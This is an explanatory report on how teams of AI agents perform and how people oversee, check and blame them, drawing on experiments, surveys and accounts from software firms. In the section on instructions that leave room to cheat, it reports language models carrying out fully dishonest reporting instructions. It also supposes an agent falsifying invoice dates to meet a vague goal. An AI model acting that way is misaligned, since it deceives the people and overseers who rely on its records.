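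The financial tasks can be divided into parts that do not depend on one another. One agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third the reports on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to read the same sources in turn and made little progress on any of them.

The Minecraft tasks are sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent on the Minecraft test, by 39% to 70%.

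Part of the explanation is that every layout had the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. If they spread their tokens evenly, the single agent had 667 per turn and the team had 173. Kim and colleagues therefore measured whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computation among agents, not whether more agents help when each brings its own budget.

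### Errors amplified 17.2 times

The best-known result from this study is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' working records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The first cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already fails on more than half of its tasks.

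The effect on results is much smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams on 63.0%, about 1.2 times as many. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the layouts, the amplification figure by itself did not significantly predict performance. Their independent teams were also a worst case by design, because nobody compared the agents' answers or took a vote. The finding supports having someone check the agents' work before merging it, but it does not show that uncoordinated agents are 17 times as dangerous.

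Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Their statistics support this less strongly than they suggest. The term that passes their strictest tests shows that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better, as one would expect. The evidence that additional agents help less on those tasks is only suggestive. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but decentralised teams beat a single agent by 6% on the office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. A company could use 45% as a warning that a team may not help, but not as a fixed limit.

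Their statistical model picks the best layout for 87% of configurations that it has not seen, compared with 20% for a random choice. It is much worse at predicting how well a layout will perform, explaining only 37% of the variation. Some of its patterns also depend on which tests are used. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier version with 180 configurations and four tests. In that version, layouts with more overhead did significantly worse when a task involved many tools, but this effect was no longer significant after the researchers added the software and computer administration tests.

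On the web research test, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. A strong orchestrator apparently could not make up for weak workers, at least when the task was to find a fact.

### What a larger team costs

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Imas and colleagues report that in early experiments by Ord (2026), output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling a team would therefore increase its output by 39% to 60%, and a team of ten would produce three to five times as much as one agent. Imas and colleagues add that extra agents improve results roughly half as much as letting one agent reason for longer, and they cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by the leading models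 to coordination among agents. In training, groups of agents easily end up working in parallel without dividing the labour.

Copies of an agent may add little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. A simpler textbook formula shows why the number matters. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

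N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2. In the law that Bertalanič and Fortuna propose, one parameter indicates whether a team has such a ceiling or whether more agents would continue to add evidence. A company could run the pilot before paying for a large team, and then try different models or a different layout if it finds a ceiling.

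Other experiments reach different conclusions about the best team size, largely because they hold different things constant. When the total amount of computing is fixed, small teams, and often single agents, do best. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment that compared a single agent with five kinds of team on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Given the same amount of computing, the single agent almost always did at least as well as the best team. Separate contexts can give teams an advantage on very long material, because models get worse at picking out what is relevant as their context fills up.

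*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens each agent used to develop an application. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the team's total use continued to rise with every agent added. The team size with the lowest use per agent doesn't necessarily produce the best application or the lowest bill.

When time is fixed instead, much larger teams can do better. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to reproduce complex programs, all using a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol. On average, a single agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests, and the programs of 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. On one of the five programs, a document converter, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and eight times as many agents (1,024) reached only 55.1%. These results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, because 128 agents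 working for six hours can use far more computing than one. A company with a deadline may be willing to pay for the extra computing. Imas and colleagues similarly point out that Ord's figures leave out the value of finishing sooner.

### Shared memory and approval gates

None of these experiments had people in the team. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University came closer by having a language model play the people. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology tasks. For each task, the team received tables of data and a question, such as in which century copper first peaked. The team had to analyse the data and submit an answer with evidence.

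Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated colleagues. One colleague's private instructions emphasised data analysis, and the other's emphasised what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The agent and the simulated colleagues all ran on DeepSeek V3.2. Kotalwar and colleagues tested 13 combinations of members and working methods and ran each three times on every task.

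A single agent scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one colleague lowered the score to 0.69 or 0.68, depending on the colleague, and adding both lowered it to 0.63, although the team of three sent more messages and did more work than the pairs. This is process loss, the gap between what a team's members could achieve together and what the team achieves. In the copper task, a colleague asked for broader evidence, but nothing obliged the agent to act on the request. The agent smoothed the data and submitted a peak in the 9th century BCE, when the correct peak was in the 35th century BCE.

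Kotalwar and colleagues then added two mechanisms. The first was a shared memory that the team wrote before starting the task. It recorded who knew what, whom to trust on which questions, how the team would divide the work and what evidence the answer needed. The members discussed and revised it until they agreed. After that, they could consult it but not change it. This is transactive memory in written form. It saves the members from learning about each other during the task, but it cannot record anything they discover later.

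The other mechanism was a set of approval gates. While writing the shared memory, the team decided which actions, such as changing the answer, needed approval and which colleague would give it. In the copper task, a colleague now checked how the agent was defining a peak before the agent wrote the answer, and the agent redid the calculation.

With both mechanisms, the team of three scored 0.76, a gain of 0.13. The number of actions hardly changed, but the members shared the initiative more evenly and sent about 18 messages per session instead of 6. The extra messages would burden people more than they burden a language model.

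| Team | Neither | Memory only | Gates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

In the team of three, the gain was 0.06 with the memory alone and 0.01 with the gates alone, so the two seem to work better together. That would make sense, because a gate is useful only if the right member guards it, and a record of who knows what has little effect if the agent can ignore it. But in the gates-only teams, the researchers had assigned the gates' owners in advance, which confounds the comparison.

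Pairs gained only 0.03 and 0.05, within the margin of error. They had less to gain, because a pair has one link and there is little doubt about who should check the agent's work, and they had lost only 0.02 or 0.03 compared with a single agent. Even the best team of three beat the single agent by only 0.05, about one standard error, and the recorded evidence supported its answers somewhat less than the single agent's. The mechanisms may have repaired most of the damage from adding members without making the extra members worth adding.

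These results are limited as evidence about offices because the people in the experiment were simulated. The "data analyst" had a paragraph of instructions about what to pay attention to but knew nothing that the agent didn't, unlike a clerk who knows that a supplier always posts a second copy. A simulated colleague also doesn't get bored with approving things, worry about contradicting a superior or have another meeting to attend, so the experiment cannot show whether an approval gate would still work on a manager's three-hundredth payment of the day.

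The simulated colleagues could see only their own past actions, whereas the agent could see everyone's. Real colleagues looking at the same screen would not have this handicap, though a shared memory may partly make up for it. Language models also graded the answers and the teamwork. The study is better evidence about a team of three agents than about two people and a machine. Earlier research found that simulated colleagues of this type reproduce some important patterns in human behavior, but Kotalwar and colleagues still want tests with real users before anyone relies on the mechanisms in high-stakes work.

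### Organisational ideas that apply to agents

The memory and the gates both come from research on people, but they helped agents that have none of the feelings or relationships of human colleagues. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) tries to separate the organisational ideas that apply to groups of agents from those that do not. Agents divide work into roles, depend on one another's results, follow recurring routines and pass work across boundaries. As a group, they can also hold knowledge that no single member has. Theories about these features of organisations should therefore apply to them.

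Motivation, professional identity, trust and moral accountability explain why people do their work, and agents have no equivalent. A human auditor may check an account carefully out of professional pride or fear of losing a licence, whereas a reviewing agent checks it because of its instructions, tools and permissions. Its developers can improve every copy at once with a better instruction. A committee of agents does not make a decision legitimate, because none of its members can answer for the result.

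The division is less clear in practice, because agents can behave like people without having the same reasons. The forecasting agents suppressed a correct minority view even though they had no careers to protect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that failures of agent teams often mirror those of human teams and can be more common. A remedy designed for people may therefore work for agents only if it does not depend on human motives. For example, having every member write down a forecast before seeing the others' could help both people and agents, but promising anonymity would help only people.

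Liu replaces the missing social explanations with a cost, the "contextual transaction cost" of making information usable when it moves from one agent to another. It includes the tokens and time for each handoff, the details that a summary leaves out, the gradual drift in meaning and the effort of checking. An extra agent is worthwhile if specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking gain more than these costs, the additional computing and the added risk together. To compare ways of organising agents, Liu uses the measure

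efficiency = quality × probability of success / (1 + λ × cost)

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose that a single agent produces work of quality 0.80 with a 90% chance of success at a cost of 1, and a team achieves 0.85 and 92% at a cost of 3. With λ at 0.1, the single agent's efficiency is 0.72/1.1 = 0.65 and the team's is 0.78/1.3 = 0.60. The team does better work but is less efficient.

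Liu tested seven forms of organisation on 8,000 simulated tasks and examined records of real language models at work. Forms that imitated human organisations often did worse than forms in which agents shared a record and adapted their coordination to the task. But the efficiency measure penalises handoffs, so forms with many handoffs start at a disadvantage by definition. The simulation is therefore more useful for working out what the theory implies than for testing it.

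Since agents cannot be accountable, Liu argues that companies need an "interface organisation" between the agents and the people who answer for their work. It specifies which results may pass to the human part of the work, what evidence must come with them and where a person must decide. In the payments unit, a draft could reach the manager only with the original invoice, a list of earlier payments against the same order and a note of anything the agents could not read.

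### When splitting the work pays

James Thompson's types of interdependence help explain when a team of agents outperforms a single agent, but his ranking of these types by how much coordination they need does not predict the order of the results.

Pooled work is the best kind to split among agents. The financial analysis was close to pooled work, because the agents could search separately and the orchestrator only had to combine their findings. The gain from splitting depends on the agents looking at different evidence.

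The sequential Minecraft tasks had the worst results, although Thompson ranked sequential work as needing less coordination than reciprocal work. Agents cannot work on a sequential task in parallel, so splitting it adds handoffs without saving time. People divide such work anyway because they have different skills, while copies of one model have the same skills.

On reciprocal work, such as repairing software, teams did slightly worse than a single agent with an equal budget. But the larger software projects in *Agensh* benefited from more agents, probably because agents can build parts of a big program at the same time and use tests to check whether the parts fit. There is little direct evidence about intensive work, where everyone has to solve a problem together. Debate helped a little with web research but made planning worse.

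The payments unit divides the work on each invoice into sequential steps, which according to these results is a poor way to use several copies of one model. It could instead give each agent a share of the invoices to read, match and draft on its own. The work would be mostly pooled, with no handoffs between steps. But the e-mailed copy of an invoice might go to one agent and the paper copy to another, so the company would still need a shared register to avoid paying twice. Every agent would also need access to everything from suppliers' e-mails to payment drafts. A company may reasonably accept slower or costlier work to keep those permissions separate, particularly if a fraudulent e-mail could mislead the agent that reads it.

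## Experiments and surveys on checking and blame

Even when a payments unit gives each agent separate permissions, somebody still has to notice when the agents' work is wrong. Researchers need real rather than simulated managers to test whether people check carefully and whom they blame when they don't.

### One set of errors, three labels

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. Of all respondents, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. These percentages count managers rather than companies, and very large companies were more likely to list agents on their charts.

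The researchers then invited the managers to an experiment. Of the 857 who completed it, they analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. Randomly assigned groups received the same documents but different accounts of how they were drafted. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. A third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

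Afterwards the managers decided whether to ask for a further review, and divided 100 points of accountability between themselves, their team, the AI system, their leaders and anyone else. On average, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The results looked different when Wiles and colleagues separated the managers whose organisation charts list agents.

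| Outcome | All managers | Organisation does not list agents | Organisation lists agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 48 (−0.4) | 49 (+1.5) | 44 (−6.9) |
| Requests for further review when a needless request had a cost | 46% (+2.6) | 45% (−3.1) | 50% (+22.1) |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59 (−1.7) | 62 (+0.5) | 51 (−9.3) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14 (+3.2) | 12 (+1.7) | 19 (+8.4) |

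Each cell shows the result with the "AI tool" label, followed in brackets by the change in points with the "AI employee" label. Wiles and colleagues think the "AI employee" label affects only managers who find it credible because their own organisation already treats agents as members. In a later version of the paper, they call the result a "hot potato" effect because managers pass the work on before anyone can blame them for it.

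The full tables come from a March 2026 draft. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, uses the 1 July version and reports the same 16% fall in accuracy. In the version with the "hot potato", the fall is 17% and the other main figures are unchanged.

### What the managers missed

The accuracy score is an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the manager flags:

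F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 70%, recall is 35% and the F1 score is 47 out of 100. A manager can't get a high score by flagging everything, which would make precision very low, or by flagging only the one obvious error, which would make recall very low.

Among managers whose organisations list agents, recall (the share of errors found) fell from 37% to 30% with the "AI employee" label. But even with the "AI tool" label, managers in the full sample found only 41% of errors, so relying on one hurried reviewer is a bigger problem for a company than what it calls its software. The score also excludes anyone who flagged nothing, so it misses the least careful approvals.

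The increase in requests for further review may have come partly from managers avoiding blame and partly from managers realising that they had checked badly. When requests carried no penalty, almost everyone made one, so Wiles and colleagues added a bet. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Since most caught fewer than half, asking was often the right decision. In organisations that list agents, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 points.

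Wiles and colleagues did not observe what the second reviewers would have found. Suppose that they would have caught 37% of whatever errors remained, and that managers' requests did not depend on how many errors they had missed. With the "AI tool" label, the two reviews together would catch

0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 = 49%

of the errors, and with the "AI employee" label they would catch

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 = 49%.

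Under these assumptions, the documents would be equally accurate, but the company would pay for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewers also checked less carefully, the documents would become less accurate.

### A small and selected subgroup

If the experiment had the same share of managers from organisations that list agents as the survey did, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. Wiles and colleagues show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the more common 95% intervals and would miss the true value one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

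This matters for some of the results behind the claim that the label has a different effect in organisations that list agents. That claim depends on the difference between the last two columns of the table. For accountability assigned to oneself, the difference is −9.8 points with a standard error of 5.2. The 90% interval runs from −18.5 to −1.2, but the 95% interval runs from −20.1 to +0.4 and so includes zero. For accuracy, the 95% interval runs from −16.0 to −0.8, which barely excludes zero. The result for further review is much firmer, with an interval of 8 to 42 points.

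Testing subgroups also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by accident. If someone makes ten independent comparisons where there is no real effect and accepts anything that passes a 10% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Researchers usually guard against this by registering the important comparisons in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the labels and outcomes but does not mention organisational charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The split by chart was not the main comparison that Wiles and colleagues had registered. But it follows from their theory, and several outcomes moved in the predicted direction, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

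Wiles and colleagues split the managers by daily AI use, by technology industry and by company size, and found no similar pattern in accuracy or requests for review. But the shift in accountability also appeared in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, where the label moved 5.5 points of it to the AI system, compared with less than one point in larger companies. A further comparison, between the AI employee and the human employee, is not an independent check because it uses the same regression with a different baseline, which makes the crucial estimates and their standard errors identical.

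No one randomly assigned organisations to list agents on their charts. Managers in organisations that listed them were more junior and more likely to have supervisors who encourage AI use, among other differences. The labels also differed in several ways. For example, they described the AI tool as one managers had "recently started using", but said ALEX-3 had been in the department for six months, and people may check a new source more closely than a familiar one. The experiment is decent evidence that a description can change how some managers review work, but weak evidence that adding an agent to a chart causes that change.

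### How the condition disappeared

Three of the four researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG sells advice on introducing AI, so it benefits if executives think the details are important and easy to get wrong. The draft reports the null average result plainly. In its summary for executives, the institute says that humanising AI can reduce review quality and shift accountability, but doesn't say in which organisations this happened. It also says the experiment showed that humanising AI can "erode professional identity", but in the March draft this link is only a correlation in the survey.

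Other accounts went further. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, from another consultancy, states without qualification that managers are 16% worse at spotting AI agents' mistakes, and misreports the 23% of managers as 23% of firms. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on leadership and AI, omits the condition and advises leaders to leave organisational charts alone. Dunham's article and SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) both open with the general claim and give the condition later.

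*SUCCESS* magazine also bases a doubtful recommendation on a detail of the experiment's design. It advises companies to make second reviews free, because requests for review fell from 98% to 45% when they carried a possible cost. But nearly everyone asks for a free review, so the second reviewer would have to read nearly everything, including work that the first had checked well.

### Blame after a joint error

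Wiles and colleagues asked managers about work they had just approved. Psychologists have more often asked outsiders to judge an accident. In experiments of this kind that Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues reported in 2020, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The main driver operated the car, and the second could step in to correct a mistake. The researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine and which of them made an error.

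When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both the person and the machine made errors, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The second situation resembles the double payment, where the matching agent's check was incomplete and the manager failed to notice. On this evidence, outsiders would probably blame the manager too much, as the idea of the moral crumple zone predicts.

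In contrast, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found in 2021 that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in comparable situations, including when the situation was harder for the machine. Participants compared a car that drove itself with a person who drove alone. Perhaps people judge machines harshly in general but excuse them when there is also a person to blame.

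In a study by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020), participants chatted through a messaging app, and some saw AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants held the other person less responsible if the app had suggested replies, and they put some of the blame on the AI system instead.

Managers in organisations that list agents behaved more like Hohenstein and Jung's participants than like the judges of the car crash. One explanation is that people who took part in the work have a reason to share blame with a machine and outsiders do not. But the studies also differ in many other ways, since one concerned a death, another an awkward chat and the third errors in a budget. None included a chain of agents, so it is unclear how people would divide blame if an orchestrator had written the faulty instruction and none of them had read it.

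### Instructions that leave room to cheat

Someone who can pass blame to a machine may also find it easier to ask for something dishonest. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in 2025. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and higher reports earned more money. Some reported the number themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

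The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Others chose example data that the machine would learn to report from. A third group set a goal with a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, which let them make the machine cheat without writing down a lie.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write rules. With the dial, more than 84% asked for at least some dishonesty. The effect appeared whether or not participants had a choice about delegating.

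Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, either for people or for large language models. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines were much more likely to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The finding about the dial depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for.

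Wiles and colleagues found that a label could weaken checking. Dishonesty can also begin before there is any work to check, and Köbis and colleagues found that the form of an instruction could make it more likely. This problem is probably worse in a modular unit. A finance director might tell an orchestrator to "keep cash in the account as long as possible", and an agent two levels below might then record invoices as arriving later than they did. The director did not ask for false dates, and each intermediate instruction might look innocent. This is an inference, because the experiment had no intermediate levels.

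### What people say about their own checking

In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive oversaw its governance, and 17% said the board did. On average, organisations had two leaders in charge. These leaders may have clearly divided responsibilities, for example with one covering legal risk and the other technology, but it could equally be that each expects the other to act. The Conference Board's finding that ownership is often unclear fits the second possibility better.

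People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports a larger Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders in 89 countries. Of these, 64% considered AI and decision-making very important to their success, but only 5% thought they were leading on it. These surveys are mostly about executives' responsibilities and don't establish whether the payments company has a person who can change the matching agent's instructions.

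Survey results also depend on who answers. Wiles and colleagues recruited through a network of paid experts, and 60% of their managers had a graduate degree. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans from a panel recruited through randomly selected addresses. One in five said that AI now handles most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This sample better represents American workers in general, but the finding concerns tasks rather than places on a chart, so it can't be used to check the 23%.

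Self-reports of checking are a weak substitute for watching people check. In organisations that list agents, 66% of managers said that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. With the "AI tool" label, however, the first group's accuracy score averaged 44 and the second group's averaged 49. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording what people do after they hand over a task, such as how much control they transfer, which checks they make and when they take control back. Its exploratory results suggest that trust ratings only partly capture these habits.

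Surveys are more useful for finding extra work that a manager's own figures would miss. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, said that AI had shifted work onto them because colleagues sent them unchecked text that they had to verify, shorten or redo. One objected to receiving AI-generated content with a request to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The sender might truthfully report saving an hour even if the text created two hours of work for the recipient.

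Confluence reports a similar complaint from a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, an office AI software company. Workers said they spent 6.4 hours a week supplying AI with context, comparing its answers and correcting them. About 69% of AI users admitted to passing on work they could not stand behind. That figure combines people who could not have explained a document with people who believed it was wrong, and these faults differ greatly in seriousness. It also depends on workers' willingness to confess, and Glean's products are supposed to supply the missing context.

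### One owner for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies assign each agent a person who is accountable for its work, set minimum standards for reviews and stop people from requesting further review instead of checking carefully. Emma Wiles told Dunham that every agent should have an owner who answers for what it does wrong. The September 2026 panel article by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG contains similar advice, but it collects the judgement of selected experts, so it cannot show that the advice works.

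The experiment did not test the remedy either. Managers in the "AI employee" group were told they supervised ALEX-3, but some still moved accountability to the software, so being named its superior was apparently not enough to prevent this. A proper test would need another group of managers who were told beforehand that they owned the agent and would have to explain any errors they let through.

An experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives some reason for optimism about such a test. Participants used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help in the same way. Each participant worked with one aid, so the result applies best to a manager with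 one agent.

In a 1999 review cited by Wiles and colleagues, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. It helps most when people know in advance that they will have to justify their decisions to a well-informed audience that cares how they decided and whose views they don't know. A finance director would come close to these conditions by asking the payments manager each month to explain how they checked five randomly chosen payments, but not by asking who was responsible only after money has disappeared.

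Even a conscientious owner may rationally stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of verification against what they personally gain from it. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can verify AI output can lead one to check carefully and the other to delegate too much. The owner's ability to spot errors and the time the company allows for checking may therefore matter more than the formal title. People Managing People similarly argues that, in governance generally, putting a name on an organisational chart achieves less than executives think. Being named as the owner may also confer only formal authority.

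Owners need to be able to admit how an agent contributed. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. An employee who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for one who had, though the supervisors were not judging the quality of the work. Owners who expect that reaction have a reason to hide an agent's role, which would make errors harder for the company to trace. The supervisors' distrust is compatible with the weaker checking that Wiles and colleagues observed, because people can distrust a report without finding its errors.

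In a modular unit, giving each agent an owner can also leave nobody responsible for how the agents work together. Suppose the payments company assigns separate owners to the reading, matching and drafting agents. After the double payment, each owner can show that their own agent followed its instructions. The company needs one more owner, who is responsible for ensuring that it pays each debt only once and who can change the record, the agents' instructions and the clerk's form.

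## Observation of mixed teams at work

Software companies have given the most detailed descriptions of who owns what in a mixed team. Their work is easy to follow because a change to a program normally arrives as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. Merging is therefore a natural point for approval, and companies differ in whom they assign to approve changes.

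### No code written by hand

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began to build a software product for internal use under the rule that no person would write any of the code. Lopopolo reports in *Harness engineering* (2026) that five months later the product had about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the agents through about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day.

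The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work must meet) and validate the outcome. An agent writes each change, reviews it, then asks other agents to review it and keeps revising until they all approve. Often it also merges the change. People may read a pull request but do not have to, and the agent is supposed to involve them only when a decision needs human judgement.

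The team supervises the agents partly through the program's structure. Every business area has the same fixed layers, which may depend on one another in only one direction. Services that all areas need, such as logging in, enter through a single interface. Automatic checks reject any change that breaks these rules, and the error message includes instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but with agents, the team needed it almost from the start.

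The team also had to write down what people normally just know. An agent cannot use an agreement that two engineers reached in a chat, so the team moved such decisions into files beside the code. It first tried one long manual, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. A file of about 100 lines now points the agents to everything else, and one agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code. The payments clerk's knowledge of suppliers' habits would belong in such a file.

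Agents copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and set agents to find and repair deviations in the background.

Few checks delay a merge, because Lopopolo considers mistakes easy to correct and waiting wasteful. That is plausible for an internal product whose users can report a fault in the morning and get a fix by the afternoon, but much less plausible when the mistake is a payment that has already left a bank account. Lopopolo also says that nobody yet knows how coherent a program built this way will remain over several years.

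### Code owners and outer layers

Anthropic's team for Claude Code, a rival coding agent, still requires a person to approve some changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked two team members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, whether a person reads every line of code. They answered that important parts of the program have a code owner, who must approve any change to them. An automated reviewer reads every pull request and is increasingly the only reviewer for changes to the outer layers of the product.

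The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, withdrew people from particular files once the automated reviewer was catching all the issues there. After an incident, the team finds the pull requests that caused it and adds them to a set of tests for future versions of the reviewer. This is a sensible way to learn, but the tests cover only failures that somebody noticed.

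Unlike the payments manager, code owners control a definite part of the work and have the expertise to judge changes to it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists other decisions that stay with specialists. Lawyers judge legal risk, security experts check the code that guards against untrusted users or data, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature is any good. The team now builds a prototype, gives it to colleagues and acts on their reactions rather than writing a long specification first, because an earlier six-month plan was out of date by the third month.

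In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. If this division also holds in larger teams, a person at the merge gate has to judge many choices that agents made.

The Claude Code team also uses an agent called Claude Tag, which works in group chats where several people can direct it. A product manager might request a feature, a designer might adjust it, and an engineer might finish it in the same conversation. The agent can start work without a request. It now produces 65% of the product engineers' merged pull requests.

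When agents start work by themselves, work can be duplicated. O'Reilly describes how Wu began to work on a complaint from users before Wu's agent noticed that a colleague's agent had already fixed it. The colleague had scheduled that agent to look for complaints that had gone unanswered for a day. This resembles the double payment, except that the second agent could see what the first had done.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for customers on software development, recommends saving the original request, the specification, the plan, the change and the review findings. These records show who asked for what, what the agent produced and who approved it, but not whether the approver had read it.

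Both accounts call for caution because they come from staff at companies that sell the agents they describe. Herrmann (2026) also argues, in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, that managers' rules take effect only as far as they become everyday habits. An account of who must approve a change is therefore better evidence of the rule than of what people do in practice.

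### More changes than anyone can read

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that code review used to keep pace with writing by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Reading one another's changes also taught the team how the whole program fitted together. Review can no longer keep pace, because agents write code faster than anyone can read it.

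Brett Lee's *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (2026) uses Anthropic's figures to report that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Someone who spent ten minutes on each change could read 48 in an eight-hour day, so keeping up with September's rate would take at least 625 people reading full time.

Other companies have a milder version of the problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and only 14% said that their organisation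 has clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applies them consistently.

LeadDev's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review, though LeadDev itself does not sell agents. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey for Undo, which sells software for tracing faults. That survey found that the main bottleneck was debugging, understanding and maintaining the code. Each survey found the bottleneck in work that its sponsor sells tools for, but in both, the difficulty now comes after the code is written.

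Tests with known defects are better evidence than opinions. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a research benchmark, compared several automated reviewers on real defects, and the strongest found only about a third of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports from the company's own records that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website if it had read every change. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would be valuable. But an analysis of past incidents does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes.

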